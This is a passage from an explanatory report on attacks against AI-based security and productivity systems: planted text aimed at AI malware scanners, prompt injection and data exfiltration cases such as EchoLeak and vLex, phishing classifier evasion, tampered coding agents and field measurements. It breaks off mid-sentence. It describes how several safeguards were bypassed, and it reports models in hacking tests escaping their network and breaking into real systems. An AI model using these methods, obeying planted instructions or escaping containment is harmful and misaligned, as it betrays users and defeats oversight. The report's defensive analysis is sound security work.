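The simplest versions seem to fail against good models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a half-finished program containing text that told any AI to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the text. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised text of this kind as irrelevant or as an injection in all seven tests. But Fetterman found that the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which makes them worthwhile for a criminal who can add the text in a minute.

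Attackers can get malware past an AI detector by giving it a false explanation of what the program is for, which is a form of information injection. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that false explanations changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict to "benign" on 30 of 35 malicious programs, while planted orders changed none of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called any of the programs benign, but they often gave a milder verdict than "malicious".

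It is harder to tell whether planted text has worked in a real attack. The security company Koi found that a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, contained a sentence vouching for the code. The package stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers, and The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads. Koi doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any scanner. The sentence may have made no difference, because npm had left the package online after another group identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases didn't flag the later versions, so the author got past them by publishing an update.

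### Making the model refuse

In 2026, some attackers began trying to stop AI models from judging their malware at all, rather than trying to get it judged safe. AI companies put safety filters, often called guardrails, around their models to block requests for things such as weapons designs. The attackers added text that looked like such a request to their malware, hoping the model would refuse to read the file.

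Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a real sample from a family of malware called Shai-Hulud. Claude refused to analyse it in every set-up he tried. Gemini refused when a program called it directly, but identified the malware when used as a chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model running on a local computer all read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. As some of the blocked answers appeared, Cohen saw the model start to describe the malware before the guardrail deleted its answer. The model had recognised the malware, so a more capable one would have done no better behind the same guardrail.

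The refusal does harm only if the scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends sending any file that a model won't analyse to other software or to a person. He tested a single file, and AI companies adjust their guardrails often, so the list of models that refused will soon be out of date. Attackers are still using the method. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes how a Russia-aligned group attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that contained a planted request about nuclear weapons.

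Planted text also gives defenders a clue, and it stands out more in a program than in a contract, because there is hardly ever an innocent reason for a program to contain a message telling an AI scanner that it is safe. Fetterman notes that the text must be readable to have any effect, so ordinary software can search for it. Older detection methods don't depend on the text. SC Media quotes researchers at the security company Socket, who found a similar trick in another set of malicious packages and said that conventional rules and behaviour checks still caught them.

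### Phishing pages

Browsers rely partly on trained classifiers to warn users about phishing pages. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, attacked the one built into Google Chrome. The classifier combined 2,130 weighted rules, based on a page's address, links and words, into a score between 0 and 1, and treated a page as phishing if the score reached 0.5. A rule counted only if all its features were present, so removing one feature from a page switched off every rule that relied on it.

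Every page the researchers altered got past the filter, and each took less than a second on average to prepare. Google retrained the weights daily, but this gave little protection because one version of the attack used only the rules and another used neither the rules nor the weights. Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also got past Bitdefender's TrafficLight, whose workings were secret. But the attacker could query a copy of Google's filter without limit and see the exact score.

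Lei and colleagues checked that the pages still worked and compared images of them before and after the changes, but didn't show them to anyone. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, did. They altered phishing pages in four ways, kept the ones that evaded their own detector, and added pages by real criminals that had evaded a commercial one. Half of the 470 participants saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw altered ones, in each case mixed with genuine pages from the same 15 well-known brands:

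| Type of phishing page | Share of views in which people recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered with extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56% |
| Altered by real criminals | 63% |

Spelling mistakes were the only change that helped people recognise the researchers' own pages as phishing. A new background changes far more of the page, but people hardly noticed it. They were also slightly worse at judging pages from brands whose websites they visited often, perhaps because they were overconfident. They all knew they were looking for phishing, so people who are busy with something else would probably do worse.

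The criminals' pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, which might suggest that evading the detector isn't worth the trouble. But a page has to get past both the software and the person:

share of people deceived = chance of passing the detector × chance of fooling the person.

The detector built by Yuan and colleagues caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages. The 2% that get through deceive 49% of the people who see them, so ordinary phishing deceives about 1% of the people it is aimed at. If altered pages always passed the detector, one with spelling mistakes would deceive 15% and one with a new background nearly half. The true advantage of altering a page is smaller, partly because some altered pages are still caught. This detector also flagged 4% of genuine pages, which would annoy a browser's users, so a real filter has to let more ordinary phishing through.

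### False faces and voices

Phishing steals a password, which a bank can replace. To make stolen passwords less useful, some banks ask customers to show their face to a camera or speak a phrase over the phone. Software turns the face or voice into a list of numbers and accepts the person if

distance(new sample, stored sample) < t,

where t is a threshold. Many systems add a liveness check, which looks for signs that a living person is present.

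An impostor can hold up an object to the camera, such as a mask or a printed photograph of the customer. The camera then records a real object, and the liveness check can look for a flat surface, odd reflections or a lack of movement. The impostor can also use software to generate a face or voice that resembles the customer's. If he plays the generated face on a screen in front of the camera, the check may detect the screen in the same way as a photograph.

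An impostor may be able to bypass the camera by feeding a video directly into the software, which receives it as if it came from the camera. (This is called video injection and is unrelated to prompt injection.) The video might be synthetic or a genuine recording of the customer. There is no mask or screen to detect, so a system that stops every mask in a laboratory could still accept an injected video. The defender has to establish that the video came from a camera. Asking for an unexpected movement, such as turning the head to the left, defeats an old recording but may not defeat a synthetic face that the impostor controls live.

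The accuracy figures for such systems are also easy to misread. Suppose a bank's face check wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000. That figure describes people who make no effort to look like the customer. An impostor who copies the customer's face deliberately reduces the distance, so his chance of success could be far higher. The bank can lower the threshold t, but then it will reject more real customers, whose faces vary with age and lighting. Customers also can't change a copied face or voice as they would a stolen password.

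### When other systems rely on the verdict

If a fraud detector misses one stolen payment, the bank loses roughly the value of that payment. A mistake by a face check can cost much more, because the systems behind it treat everything the impostor does next as the customer's actions. For example, he might register a new phone, and the fraud detector would then count his payments as coming from a familiar device. Similarly, malware that gets past a detector can use any files and accounts available to the person who opened it.

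How much damage a miss does depends on how the institution arranges its checks. Suppose a company has two malware detectors that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of malware, and that their mistakes are independent. If both examine every file, the share that gets past them is m₁ × m₂. To save money, the company might instead run the second, slower detector only on files that the first one finds suspicious. Malware then gets through if either detector misses it:

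m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

| Share the first detector misses | Both examine every file | Second examines only flagged files |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 80%, under attack | 8% | 82% |

The second detector misses 10% in each case. It still stops most of the malware that gets past the first detector if it examines every file, but none of it if it examines only the files that the first one flags.

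Detectors can also depend on one another through their training data. McFadden and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least two of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' products, had flagged it. This method is common, since nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of apps by hand. But malware that evades those scanners may be labelled harmless in the training data.

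## How can an institution's own AI be used to attack it?

Malware that gets past a detector still has to find something worth stealing. An AI system inside the institution may already have permission to open valuable files, and an attacker who can influence the system can use that permission. Computer scientists call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

### A program that served two masters

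The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare let it write to the folder that held them. The company's billing records were in the same folder. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the records, using the permission Tymshare had given it for keeping statistics.

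Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have needed to supply a key to the billing file, and didn't have one.

Tymshare's customer was entitled to give the compiler orders, but a language model may also follow orders from someone who has no right to give them. A law firm's AI contract reviewer, for example, reads the other side's contract in the same stream as the firm's instructions, and may follow instructions planted in it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Capabilities alone would not solve the problem, because the reviewer needs a key to the firm's files to answer the firm's own lawyers, and a planted instruction may cause it to use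 that key. In the worst case, he argues, the attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do.

### Reading, reaching and sending

The other side in a negotiation can use a planted instruction to steal another client's documents only if the law firm's AI contract reviewer can both search the firm's files and send messages. If it can search but not send messages, only the firm's own lawyer will see what it finds.

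Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining these three things in one system: untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison is one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection". The number of possible routes for a theft is

sources of untrusted content × stores of private data × ways out.

A system with five sources, four stores and three ways out has 60 routes. A fourth way out adds 20 more, though the person approving it may see only one small new feature.

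Some ways for data to leave a system are easy to overlook. When a chat window displays an image, the user's browser requests it from a web address, and that address can contain text. A model that can only write answers may therefore still be able to send data to whoever owns the address by including such an image in its answer.

The untrusted content can also come from a supplier. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts meant to obtain local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to combat abuse.

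Willison's three conditions describe how an attacker can make a model leak data. An attacker who wants the user's password may need only untrusted content and an interface that displays content unsafely, as with the legal assistant Vincent.

### A false login screen in Vincent

Vincent, made by the company vLex, helps lawyers with research and analyses documents they upload. Lee and Wood write that the flaw was discovered in December 2025 and that more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use the vLex platform. The software company Clio had bought vLex for $1 billion the month before the discovery.

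*Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes how the security company PromptArmor got vLex's AI assistant, Vincent, to display a fake login screen. Its researchers took a study of case law, of the kind a lawyer might find online, and added white text containing a quotation from an invented witness, with web page code inside the quotation. When a user uploaded the document and asked for its direct quotations, Vincent included the invented one. The browser treated the code as part of Vincent's page and ran it. A copy of the vLex login screen, loaded from the researchers' server, then covered the chat and sent them any password the user typed.

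The hidden text that PromptArmor published doesn't instruct the model to do anything, although PromptArmor calls this a prompt injection. The user asked for quotations and Vincent supplied them, including one that a human reader couldn't see. A model that never obeyed planted instructions might well have given the same answer. The serious failure was in the interface, which ran code from an untrusted document instead of displaying it as text. Web developers have dealt with this flaw, known as cross-site scripting, for decades.

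Lee and Wood conclude that firms should check documents before the AI reads them rather than check its answers. That is good advice for preventing slanted summaries, but in this case checking the answer would have worked whatever the document contained, because an answer to a lawyer's question doesn't need to run code.

The fake screen worked only if the lawyer typed a password. But PromptArmor also found that code in an answer could read the user's session cookies, small pieces of data that keep a person logged in. An attacker who copied them might have been able to act as the lawyer and see client data. Vincent stored its chats, so the code could run again whenever someone reopened one.

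The code in this attack ran in the browser of the person reading the answer. PromptArmor's first account, *CaseBreak*, called the danger "remote code execution", which might suggest that an attacker could take over vLex's servers. The later version makes clear that the researchers found no way to run code on the servers or to take one customer's data through another's account.

vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them. PromptArmor named no victims, and its demonstration used its own document. That doesn't prove that nobody else had found the flaw, since a lawyer who typed a password into the false screen might have noticed nothing odd.

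A legal AI company can also expose its clients' files without any planted text. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes how an ordinary software flaw at Filevine, another such company, gave a researcher access to over 100,000 confidential files. Filevine fixed the flaw after the researcher reported it.

### An email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and company files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a stranger could steal some of that information by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

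The attacker's email stays in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the message. The email contains instructions for the model to put the most sensitive details available to it into the web address of an image. When Copilot displays its answer, the employee's software requests the image, which sends the details to the attacker. Reports call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

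Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for planted instructions | The email read like a request to the employee |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The link was in a format that the filter missed |
| A rule that allowed images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the outside address |

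The attack depended on ordinary software failures as well as on the model following instructions in an email. The Teams service was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because it used its approved status to fetch an address chosen by the attacker. If either the link filter or the image rule had worked, the data would not have left automatically.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security made it public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives two severity ratings for the flaw: 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

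Willison lists more than a dozen demonstrations of prompt injection against products before EchoLeak, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was also a demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a working product.

Similar flaws have kept appearing, as Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records. In September 2025, researchers planted instructions in a web form that feeds sales enquiries to Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved address had expired, so the researchers bought it and received the data there. In May 2026, it emerged that Microsoft's newer Copilot Cowork could email its user without the user's approval. Images in those emails could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files.

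A flaw in Claude made public in July 2026 shows that an attacker may need little more than a website to get private data from an AI. Anthropic had blocked Claude from opening web addresses it had composed itself, which kept it from sending out private data in them, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling Claude to find its user's profile by spelling the user's name through the links. Each link Claude followed revealed one letter to Paul, who obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

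Some models are much easier to deceive than others. In NIST tests cited in the survey, agents running DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send passwords or similar secrets to an attacker in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in its coding agent. Those attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the result is confirmed, attackers can still use routes that don't involve deceiving a model.

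### Keys held by a chatbot's supplier

Many companies use Drift, an AI chat agent, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Drift sends the information it collects to each company's sales database, often one run by Salesforce. This requires an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one online service use an account on another without the password. Salesloft, which supplies Drift, held these tokens for its customers.

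Hackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce databases (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The hackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

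The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of over 700 organisations that might have been affected, and that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were. The hackers may not have taken data from every organisation Google counted, and some victims may not have come forward. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the stolen tokens also worked for other services that customers had connected, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

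The thieves in this case stole the permissions and used them directly, without deceiving a model into acting as a confused deputy, which uses its permissions for the wrong person. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign resulted from the intrusion into its GitHub account, not from a weakness in Drift. But CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the hackers got into either GitHub or Drift's cloud environment.

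The AI mattered mainly because it gave hundreds of companies a reason to store keys with the same supplier. A chatbot that only answered questions from a public web page would not have needed those keys.

Suppliers can also leak what customers type. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing marked web addresses and login details that nobody else should have known. Third parties opened some of the addresses and tried the login details, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos attributed this to break-ins at some suppliers, unauthorised reading of customers' prompts at others, and poor handling of data.

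### Tampered models and coding tools

An attacker can tamper with AI software before an institution installs it. The simplest way is to put harmful code in a model file that uses a format called pickle, which can contain ordinary code that runs when someone loads the file. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. One gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The survey found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor trained into a released model.

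Coding agents are an attractive target because they run commands on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions. In July 2025, an attacker exploited a failure of ordinary software security, a token with excessive permissions, to add an instruction to the official release of Amazon Q, a coding agent. The instruction was to delete local files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so the incident did not show whether the model would have followed the instruction. Amazon replaced the release.

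A month later, attackers slipped malware into Nx, a set of tools for building software. The malware looked for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q on the developer's computer and tried to make the agent search for sensitive files, using settings that skip the usual approval requests. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, since the agent would have had no good way to tell the malware's request from the developer's. But the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched by itself, so the agent would mainly have made the search more thorough.

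Attackers also exploited coding agents in May 2026, when malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. It changed the settings of Claude Code and a popular code editor so that it ran again whenever the developer started the agent or opened the project. Replacing the model would not have removed the malware. Attackers have also put malicious add-ons in public collections of "skills", which contain instructions and code for agents. Researchers examined 98,380 skills, confirmed that 157 (0.16%) were malicious, and attributed over half of those to one actor.

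In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, with no outside attacker involved. It was the most serious intrusion by an AI system that year. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's internal network and used it to reach the internet. They then uploaded datasets to Hugging Face with configuration files that made its servers run code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. It found that the models had accessed five datasets, apparently related to the test, and some search records, but had not altered any public model.

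These models' task was to solve hacking challenges, so nobody had to trick them. The failures were in the network that should have contained the models and in Hugging Face's handling of uploaded files. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it on. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

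### Private records in a model's answers

An attacker may be able to learn about a model's training data just by asking it questions. Models often fit the records they learned from better than new ones, and a membership-inference attack uses this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data.

Suppose a bank trains a model on customers in a debt-relief programme, to predict who will recover. Merely being in the data reveals that someone was in the programme. An attacker who knows a person's details and how things turned out submits the details and checks whether the model is unusually confident of the right answer. If a share t of training records passes this test, and a share f of other records does, then

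odds after a pass = odds before × t / f.

With t = 40% and f = 10%, a pass quadruples the odds that a person was in the programme. If half of the people tested were in the programme, 80% of those who pass were in it, but the figure falls to about 0.4% if only one in 1,000 was. An experiment that tests equal numbers of members and non-members can therefore make an attack look much more useful than it would be against the general public. The attack is most harmful to people the attacker already has some reason to suspect of having been in the programme.

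A language model may reproduce the record itself. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on old settlements and offers it to clients as a chatbot, a client could type the opening words of a confidential settlement and let the model continue. The model might give the real amount, or it might invent one that looks just as plausible. The firm can measure the danger beforehand by planting invented secrets in the training data and checking how highly the finished model ranks them among all the possibilities:

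exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

If there are 10,000 possible amounts and the model ranks the planted one first, the exposure is 13.3 bits, and an attacker could probably recover the planted amount. If the model ranks it 5,000th, about what would be expected by chance, the exposure is 1 bit.

Both attacks require access to the model's answers, but neither requires a break-in or deceives the model about who is giving the orders. A contract reviewer that only the firm's lawyers can use is therefore much safer than a public chatbot. Keeping the settlements in a searchable document store also gives the firm more control than training the model on them, because software can check whether a user may see a document before fetching it, but can't make the same check on something the model has memorised.

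### Alarms raised on purpose

An attacker can also make a detector raise too many alarms. Suppose a bank's investigators can check 100 alerts a day, as in the Worldline set-up, and the detector usually produces 100, of which 70 are real frauds. A gang then adds D decoys that look just as suspicious. If the investigators choose among the alerts at random, the share they check is

100 / (100 + D).

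With 300 decoys, they check a quarter of the alerts and find about 18 of the 70 frauds. Making decoys with stolen cards would be expensive, but accomplices could send odd-looking transfers between their own accounts and get the money back. The bank's best response is probably to recognise that the accounts are connected and investigate them together.

Reviewers may also become careless. Willison describes an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid developers had to approve or refuse a coding agent's actions. One request partway through was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Everyone had the same kind of session, so the test doesn't show how many more would have refused if they had seen fewer requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval.

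Deliberately triggered fraud alerts can harm customers directly. Someone who knows a victim's card number can attempt a few payments that are bound to look fraudulent, and the bank will freeze the card. The detector correctly detects misuse, but the customer still can't pay with the card.

An attacker could also use a bank's fraud detector to harm a business. Many fraud detectors use a shop's recent fraud rate to judge new payments. If a shop takes 1,000 payments a week and one is fraudulent, its fraud rate is 0.1%. A rival who makes 20 payments there with stolen cards raises the rate to about 2%, and the detector may start to refuse the shop's honest customers. The bank could give shops' fraud history less weight, but it would then catch fewer thieves at the shops they often use.

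## How often do such attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, and many of their experiments gave the attacker help that a criminal would lack, such as a copy of the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group that included staff of Meta and the security company Norton, argued that criminals mostly rely on guesswork and simple tricks because these already succeed. An attacker who can get past a detector by blurring a logo doesn't need a more complex method.

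### Three cases from industry

One of the three cases in the group's evidence was Facebook, where spam has to get past four layers of checks. Facebook looks first for signs that a program is doing the posting, then for a fake or stolen account, and then for behaviour typical of spammers. The last layer is a classifier that examines the post itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, and Facebook may respond to the same post in different ways. An attack that learns from a model's answers needs clearer answers than these. This explains why such attacks would be difficult, but it doesn't show what spammers tried.

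In July 2022, a commercial phishing detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain, for analysts to check. Researchers looked through about 4,600 of them and stopped once they had found 100 that someone might have altered to deceive the detector. The alterations were crude. In 25 pages the impersonated company's name appeared in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

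However, this sample would miss the best attacks. The analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently judged harmless, and a good gradient-based attack would produce such a page. The researchers also couldn't tell from a finished page how its author had made it. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

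The remaining case was a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed it with every page and every detector. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, but there were two of them and they finished on the 42nd and last day. A contestant working alone had finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages. Researchers usually measure the cost of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and expertise. (The number of days exaggerates the winners' effort, since they spent some of the time waiting to see how their rivals did.)

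Published research concentrated on problems other than attacks outside the laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on a real system.

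### What outsiders could reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) used an anonymous questionnaire to ask practitioners how much access outsiders had to their systems. Between April and July 2023, they used social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts to recruit 271 people who worked with AI models or data.

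Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access that a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box attack. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Number of queries | Respondents who allowed it | Published attacks that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
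| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |

The other 19% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers allow the attacker too many queries, because few systems set their limit at the number most attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit, and about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000. The gap between research and practice is therefore smaller than the table suggests, though it is still wide for a bank's fraud detector, where every query is an attempted payment.

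Researchers studying poisoning made similar assumptions. Of 16 published attacks, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more, but 72% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Attackers may still be able to poison a model without that access, because many of these respondents collected some of their data from public sources, and 48% of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained. Souly and colleagues later showed in experiments that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

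Respondents could report only the access they knew about, and just 4.8% worked in finance or insurance. The researchers also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey probably provides little evidence about language models set up for one task.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Employers now use language models to screen job applications, which gives applicants a reason to attack the models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their software looked for text that was tiny or matched the background, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had meant to manipulate the screening. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

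Search Engine Journal reports that 1% of résumés were flagged for hidden text. More than 90% of these hid only material such as lists of skills or phrases copied from the job advertisement, as the article explains, although one of its headings says that 1% of résumés "now carry hidden instructions". The published percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. The other flagged résumés are information injection if the applicant invented the skills, but some of the skills may be genuine.

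The 1% figure is also uncertain. A manual check suggested that 86% of the flags were correct, which would lower the figure slightly. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call it a lower bound, because the software may have missed some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of such résumés could still contain it. The true figure could therefore be as high as 4%.

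Applicants were hiding text before language models became common in hiring. In the study's longer-running collection, the rate of hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

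None of the résumés contained the unnatural strings that an optimised attack typically produces, which supports the claim that real attackers use simple methods. But the search covered only hidden text, and the language model might have classified a meaningless string as a file-conversion error.

The study didn't measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which planted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used the trick, but the advantage collapsed when many of them used it.

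### Web pages and "Summarize with AI" buttons

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Cases from two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which used one of 54 templates. The most common template told the model to return random numbers.

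Many of the people who planted this text were defending their websites against AI. About 4,100 of the injections tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. The repetition suggests that most people copied their text, but the search method exaggerates how repetitive the injections are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an attacker who used original wording or planted false information without an instruction.

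Some companies use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant a favourable view of the company in an assistant's memory. Many of these links were behind a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that, it might favour the company in later conversations about other topics.

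All 31 companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they changed an assistant's recommendations. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, because protections had improved. More than 31 companies are probably doing this, since Microsoft looked only at links sent by email.

### An attack that anyone can write

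A gradient attack on a fraud detector takes technical skill, but a language model can follow instructions in ordinary language, so a job applicant can attack one by writing a sentence in white text. The applicant can test the sentence on a public chatbot first, although the employer's system may respond differently.

People can copy the attack without knowing how it works. Microsoft traced the button prompts to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins, that their makers advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

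Cheap attacks are worth trying even if they seldom work. An attack pays on average if

chance of success × gain > cost of trying + expected penalty.

Suppose a successful attack is worth €1,000. A client who pays a specialist €5,000 for an attack that works 90% of the time loses money. A line of white text that takes a minute to add and works 1% of the time brings in €10 on average, before any penalty. The fines and other sanctions for hidden text in court filings lower that return, but only where someone is likely to find the text.

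Criminals also use more sophisticated attacks, though. The malware operation that Sophos uncovered, for example, used automated testing that was far more systematic than guesswork, although it didn't need gradients.

### What incident databases can support

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both crimes and demonstrations by researchers. Since 2025 it has graded each technique by the evidence for it. According to its *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. A single incident is enough for a grade of "realized", so the grade doesn't show whether a technique is common.

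The catalogue held only 33 case studies in autumn 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group contributed more than 20 new ones. This increase reflects the project's work at least as much as any change in what attackers do.

The AI Incident Database is larger but covers failures of every kind, including many with no attacker. It contained 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), and 1,366 by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database's more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

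*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of these databases depend on news coverage rather than reports from victims. Under the paper's definition, an AI security incident must affect the AI system and result in harm. The Parauapebas petition received plenty of press coverage but would probably not qualify, because there is no evidence that its hidden line affected any AI. If a bank kept quiet about a theft carried out by attacking its AI, the databases would miss it even though it met the definition.

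Automated collection makes a database bigger without making it more reliable. The OECD's AI incident monitor has more than 16,600 entries. Its AI-generated summary of the Microsoft finding, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (OECD, 2026), puts the number of companies involved at over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

Institutions have good reasons not to report attacks. A bank that explained how a thief got past its fraud detector might alarm its customers and help other thieves. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many attacks go unreported for such reasons. Bieringer and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to improve the data, and the EU's AI Act already requires it for serious incidents involving some general-purpose models. That requirement applies to the models' providers, so it doesn't cover a bank that builds its own fraud detector.

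### Attacks that look like ordinary mistakes

An institution may not know that anyone attacked its AI. The bank profiled by Mestre and colleagues has about 3,360 frauds a day and misses 570 of them. Suppose a gang disguises 30 payments that the detector would otherwise have caught, so that it misses 600. If each fraud has the same independent chance of getting through, the daily number of misses has a standard deviation of

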